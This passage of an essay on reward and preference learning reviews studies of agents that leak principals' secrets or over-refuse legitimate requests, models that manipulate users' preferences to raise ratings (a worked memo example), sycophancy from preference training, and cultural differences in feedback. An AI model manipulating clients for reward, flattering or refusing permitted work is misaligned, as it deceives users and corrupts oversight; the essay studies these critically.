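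The fourth draft is the best by any of these rules, but the model has to generate it first. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes treating conflicts between values as a negotiation in which the model asks questions instead of guessing. Here the model could ask the second partner whether a separate file would be enough. When no draft can satisfy both partners, somebody has to decide whose approval counts. Some objections shouldn't be averaged with other scores. If the board has ruled out joint ventures, a high score from a partner who likes them doesn't make up for recommending one.

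The person talking to an agent may also be someone it shouldn't try to please. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested agents that act for one person while talking to another. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller will accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal this. A bad agent names the minimum when the buyer asks, or gives in when the buyer threatens to leave. An agent can also be too guarded, for instance by refusing to summarize the seller's own notes for the seller.

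The benchmark has 75 items like this, and the main comparison used 36 of them. Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20% of runs. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused legitimate requests. A prompt with rules about loyalty didn't help those three, and it made another model refuse its own client in 9 of 12 test conversations. Labeling each message with who would read the reply cut that to 3.

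When Li and Shi applied reinforcement learning with a single reward to their best small Qwen model, failures rose from 33 to 46 out of 108. They conclude that there is a structural trade-off between leaking secrets and refusing too much. That seems too strong, since most of the training experiments used one small model, and language models played the other parties. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills.

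The same problem could still arise with the memo. To estimate profits, an agent might ask a Vietnamese distributor for prices. The distributor would be pleased if the agent revealed the most the client would pay, and a system that rewarded the agent for friendly replies would count that as success. Feedback therefore needs a record of who gave it and whether the agent was working for them.

### Rewarding a change of mind

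A client's wishes can also change because of what the model does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If it is rewarded for her later satisfaction, it can increase its reward by soothing her worries about her health.

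In their formal model, the reward for an action is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that results. θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it.

Suppose a client rates a monthly memo out of 10. It gives sourced memos a 6, because they arrive late, and unsourced ones a 2. The model could spend the first month convincing the client that sources are a waste of time, after which unsourced memos would get a 9. These are the totals after ten months:

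| What the model does | Ratings given at the time | Judged by the client's original standards | Judged by the client's final standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes sourced memos | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Talks the client out of wanting sources | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | 20 | 90 |

With ratings given at the time, persuasion first produces the higher total in the third month (20 points against 18). Training the model to maximize only the current month's rating would prevent that, but not if the client rates each memo after the persuasion has worked. The unsourced memo would then beat the sourced one by 9 to 6 in the first month. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this last case, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

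Judging the memos by a different version of the client's preferences doesn't fully solve the problem either.

| Whose preferences count | Objection |
|---|---|
| The client's earlier ones | The client can't benefit from learning something, such as that the tariff has risen |
| The client's later ones | The model gains by making the client easier to please |
| The ones the client would endorse after careful thought | Somebody has to decide what those are |

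Following a person's earlier preferences can also lead to a result they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

They compare eight standards and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious standards allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. In some of their examples, the AI can meet this standard only by doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that any standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting people's choices from shaping what they want.

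Carroll and colleagues use small invented cases, which show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the theory. In office work, the reason for a change often helps distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. A memo should sometimes change its reader's mind, and a client who drops a plan after seeing an accurate profit estimate hasn't been manipulated. But if the only recorded reason for lowering the weight on sources is a message from the model, someone other than the client should check that reason before the new weight affects training.

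## Requests whose meaning depends on culture

The same request can mean different things in different countries. An American manager at the water-filter company who asks for "the price per filter" probably expects dollars, while a French manager probably expects euros. Culture can also affect what a reader considers good work and how the reader shows satisfaction or annoyance. Any of these differences can distort a reward based on the reader's reaction.

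### Recognizing a background without using it

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built 4,992 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Most of the questions are about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, where the country settles the right unit. The conversations come in six versions:

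| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the question |
| Neutral | A conversation without cultural clues, which mentions "an online platform" |
| One clue | A conversation that stops after the first clue, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac |
| Two clues | A conversation that stops after a second clue, such as a French phone number |
| Full | The whole conversation, with both clues |
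| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

After one clue, the best model in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two it was almost always right. The same models did much worse at choosing units, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's background. They got 30% to 60% right without any clues, because the picture often suggests a plausible unit, and improved only slowly as clues were added.

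The gap mostly closed when Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, though smaller models still lagged. The models evidently had both pieces of knowledge but hadn't combined them. This skill would be easy to reward in training because a program can check the unit, but the team didn't try that. The test also required a single value and unit, so a model couldn't write "40 °C (104 °F)", which is often the best answer for a mixed audience.

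Other questions had no correct answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening, or whether a picture shows "few" or "some" objects. For these, the team measured how often a model's answer changed with the user's country. Answers varied more as the model got more clues. When the user stated a country, the Chinese model Qwen-32B changed its answer least for Chinese users (1.5% of the time) and most for Americans (3.8%), but the margin of error for each country is about 4 percentage points. If a manager asks for a draft "this evening", a model can't determine the deadline from a unit table or a country label.

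Training may make models worse at handling requests whose meaning depends on culture. In *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models questions in 12 languages without naming a country, such as when the tax year ends. In languages other than English, 50% of the responses included the US answer, compared with the 26% expected from cases where the local answer happens to match the US one. The bias toward US answers was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models before that training. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

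### Declining a supplier's offer

Suppose the water-filter company asks a model to write an email turning down a supplier of filter cartridges. In *Mitigation in Turning down Business Proposals across Cultures*, De Rycker compared 21 letters of this kind, which student teams in Belgium and the US wrote during a business simulation. The Americans were no blunter than the Belgians, contrary to popular accounts of national character. Both groups usually opened with something pleasant, gave a reason and ended on a positive note.

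Seven of the 12 Belgian letters expressed regret, compared with one of the nine American ones. All the American letters thanked the supplier, but only two-thirds of the Belgian ones did.

The rubrics below assume that readers want what writers in their country tend to write, which De Rycker didn't test. The weights are invented.

| Criterion | Weight for Belgian readers | Weight for American readers |
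|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that the answer is no | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a reason | 3 | 3 |
| Expresses regret | 2 | 0 |
| Thanks the supplier | 1 | 3 |

A clear, reasoned email that expresses regret but no thanks scores 0.9 with the Belgian rubric and 0.7 with the American one. One that expresses thanks but no regret scores 0.8 with the Belgian rubric and 1.0 with the American one. The two rubrics would therefore train a model to prefer different emails. But an email with both regret and thanks gets full marks from both, so one model can satisfy both rubrics. That would change if American readers counted the apology as a fault. De Rycker cites a business-writing textbook according to which apologies are out of place here, because turning down a proposal wrongs nobody.

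Writers' habits are also an unreliable guide to readers' preferences. Ohio State News' *up front rejection the best policy for most refusal letters* describes experiments by the researcher Locker, who had 886 students assess a letter refusing them credit and 663 others assess a rejection from graduate school. Locker concluded that pleasant openings and endings may annoy many readers. Yet 95% of the letters in De Rycker's study opened pleasantly, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to do the same, even though it may not help.

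The relationship between the two companies may matter as much as their nationalities. *Saying “no” in emails in Mandarin Chinese and Australian English* (Li, 2022) found that both groups usually stated the refusal directly, but the Chinese writers did more to soften it beforehand and were more sensitive to social status. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that Korean emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. A rubric that rewards brevity would penalize that remark as padding.

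### What a rating or a complaint means

Two clients who are equally happy with an email can also rate it differently. In earlier research cited by Oh and colleagues, Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores.

Suppose one client rates a weak, an ordinary and an excellent draft 6, 8 and 10, while another rates comparable drafts 4, 5 and 6. The six ratings average 6.5. If that average is the baseline, the second client's excellent draft has an advantage of −0.5, the same as the first client's weak draft, so training makes both less likely.

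Subtracting each client's average rating and dividing by the spread of that client's ratings fixes this, giving both excellent drafts about +1.2. But the correction needs several ratings from each client, and it would also remove the second client's low scores if those drafts really were worse, perhaps because the model writes poorly in that client's language. Having each client choose between two drafts avoids the rating scale, but it also can't show that both drafts were bad.

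Complaints are harder to adjust for culture because they have no scale. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) summarizes studies in which Western participants preferred direct advice, such as "Drink water", while East Asian participants preferred indirect advice, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches". If people complain in the style they prefer for advice, it is even harder to tell whether a client's follow-up question is a complaint.

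Findings about how people in different countries react to machines sometimes conflict, so it would be a mistake to treat this as a rule about Japanese or American clients. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) describes one study in which Americans liked robots more when they looked more human, while Japanese participants liked them less. In another, human likeness made Americans less comfortable but not Japanese participants. None of this research trained a model on ratings or complaints from different countries, so it doesn't show how much these habits would distort a reward.

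### Disagreement between and within countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on which answers people prefer. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

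People in the same country also disagreed. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers varied in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, and in whether they gave more weight to security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within all five countries. But the 21 models tested nearly always leaned secular and toward self-expression in English, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

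This uniformity limits what a company can learn from people's choices. If none of the four drafts of the supplier email expresses regret, a client who wants an apology can't show that by choosing a draft. When four answers were drawn from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

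In training experiments, models learned to favor a chosen set of values much better from these varied answers than from ordinary ones. Models trained on the varied answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to half the time for models trained on ordinary answers. GPT-4o made the choices in these experiments, so they show that varied options make a preference easier to learn, but they don't show whether people liked the result. Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries.

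### Whose rubric to use

A single rubric for everyone works well for the parts of an email that all readers need. For example, a supplier in any country has to understand that the answer is no.

Rubrics by country make sense for units, currencies and tax rules, but they work badly for courtesy. A rubric that required every Belgian email to express regret would fail five of De Rycker's 12 Belgian letters. Telling a model to infer the user's background before answering helped with units, but it could make courtesy worse, because the model might decide that a client is Belgian and add an unwanted apology. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that treating countries as cultures can reinforce stereotypes, and they chose units partly because those are relatively safe to personalize.

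A client's country can still be the basis for a weak first guess, but one edit from the client can outweigh it. Suppose the model starts with a 58% chance that a Belgian client wants regret expressed, based on those letters. The client then deletes the apology from a draft. If clients who want an apology delete it 10% of the time and those who don't want one delete it 60% of the time, the chance falls to 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.252), or about 19%.

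The obvious next step is to train on each person's own feedback, but the gains so far are small. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the generic model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's preferences and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
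| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled preferences. Adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points, perhaps because PRISM has little data on each person (a median of 19 comparisons). The prompted models did worst largely because their answers were shorter. Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic, so some of the higher ratings may reflect flattery.

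These conversations were about subjects such as personal values and emotional well-being, not business emails. In office work, an organization may be a better unit than a person because it provides more examples to learn from, and its staff can write down a house style and correct it.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for this feedback. When GPT-4o played each participant and was given that person's conversations, it picked their favorite model only 40% of the time, but the participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. The simulation recovered the broad order of the models, so it is more useful for comparing products than for learning what one client wants.

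People also seem to prefer that a system ask. When Kirk and colleagues had participants rate the acceptability of ways to personalize a model, methods based on stated preferences or explicit judgments averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history averaged 53. For the supplier email, asking "Do you want to keep working with this supplier?" would probably be more useful than asking about nationality. The client can answer in a word, and the answer would help the model decide how much to soften the refusal.
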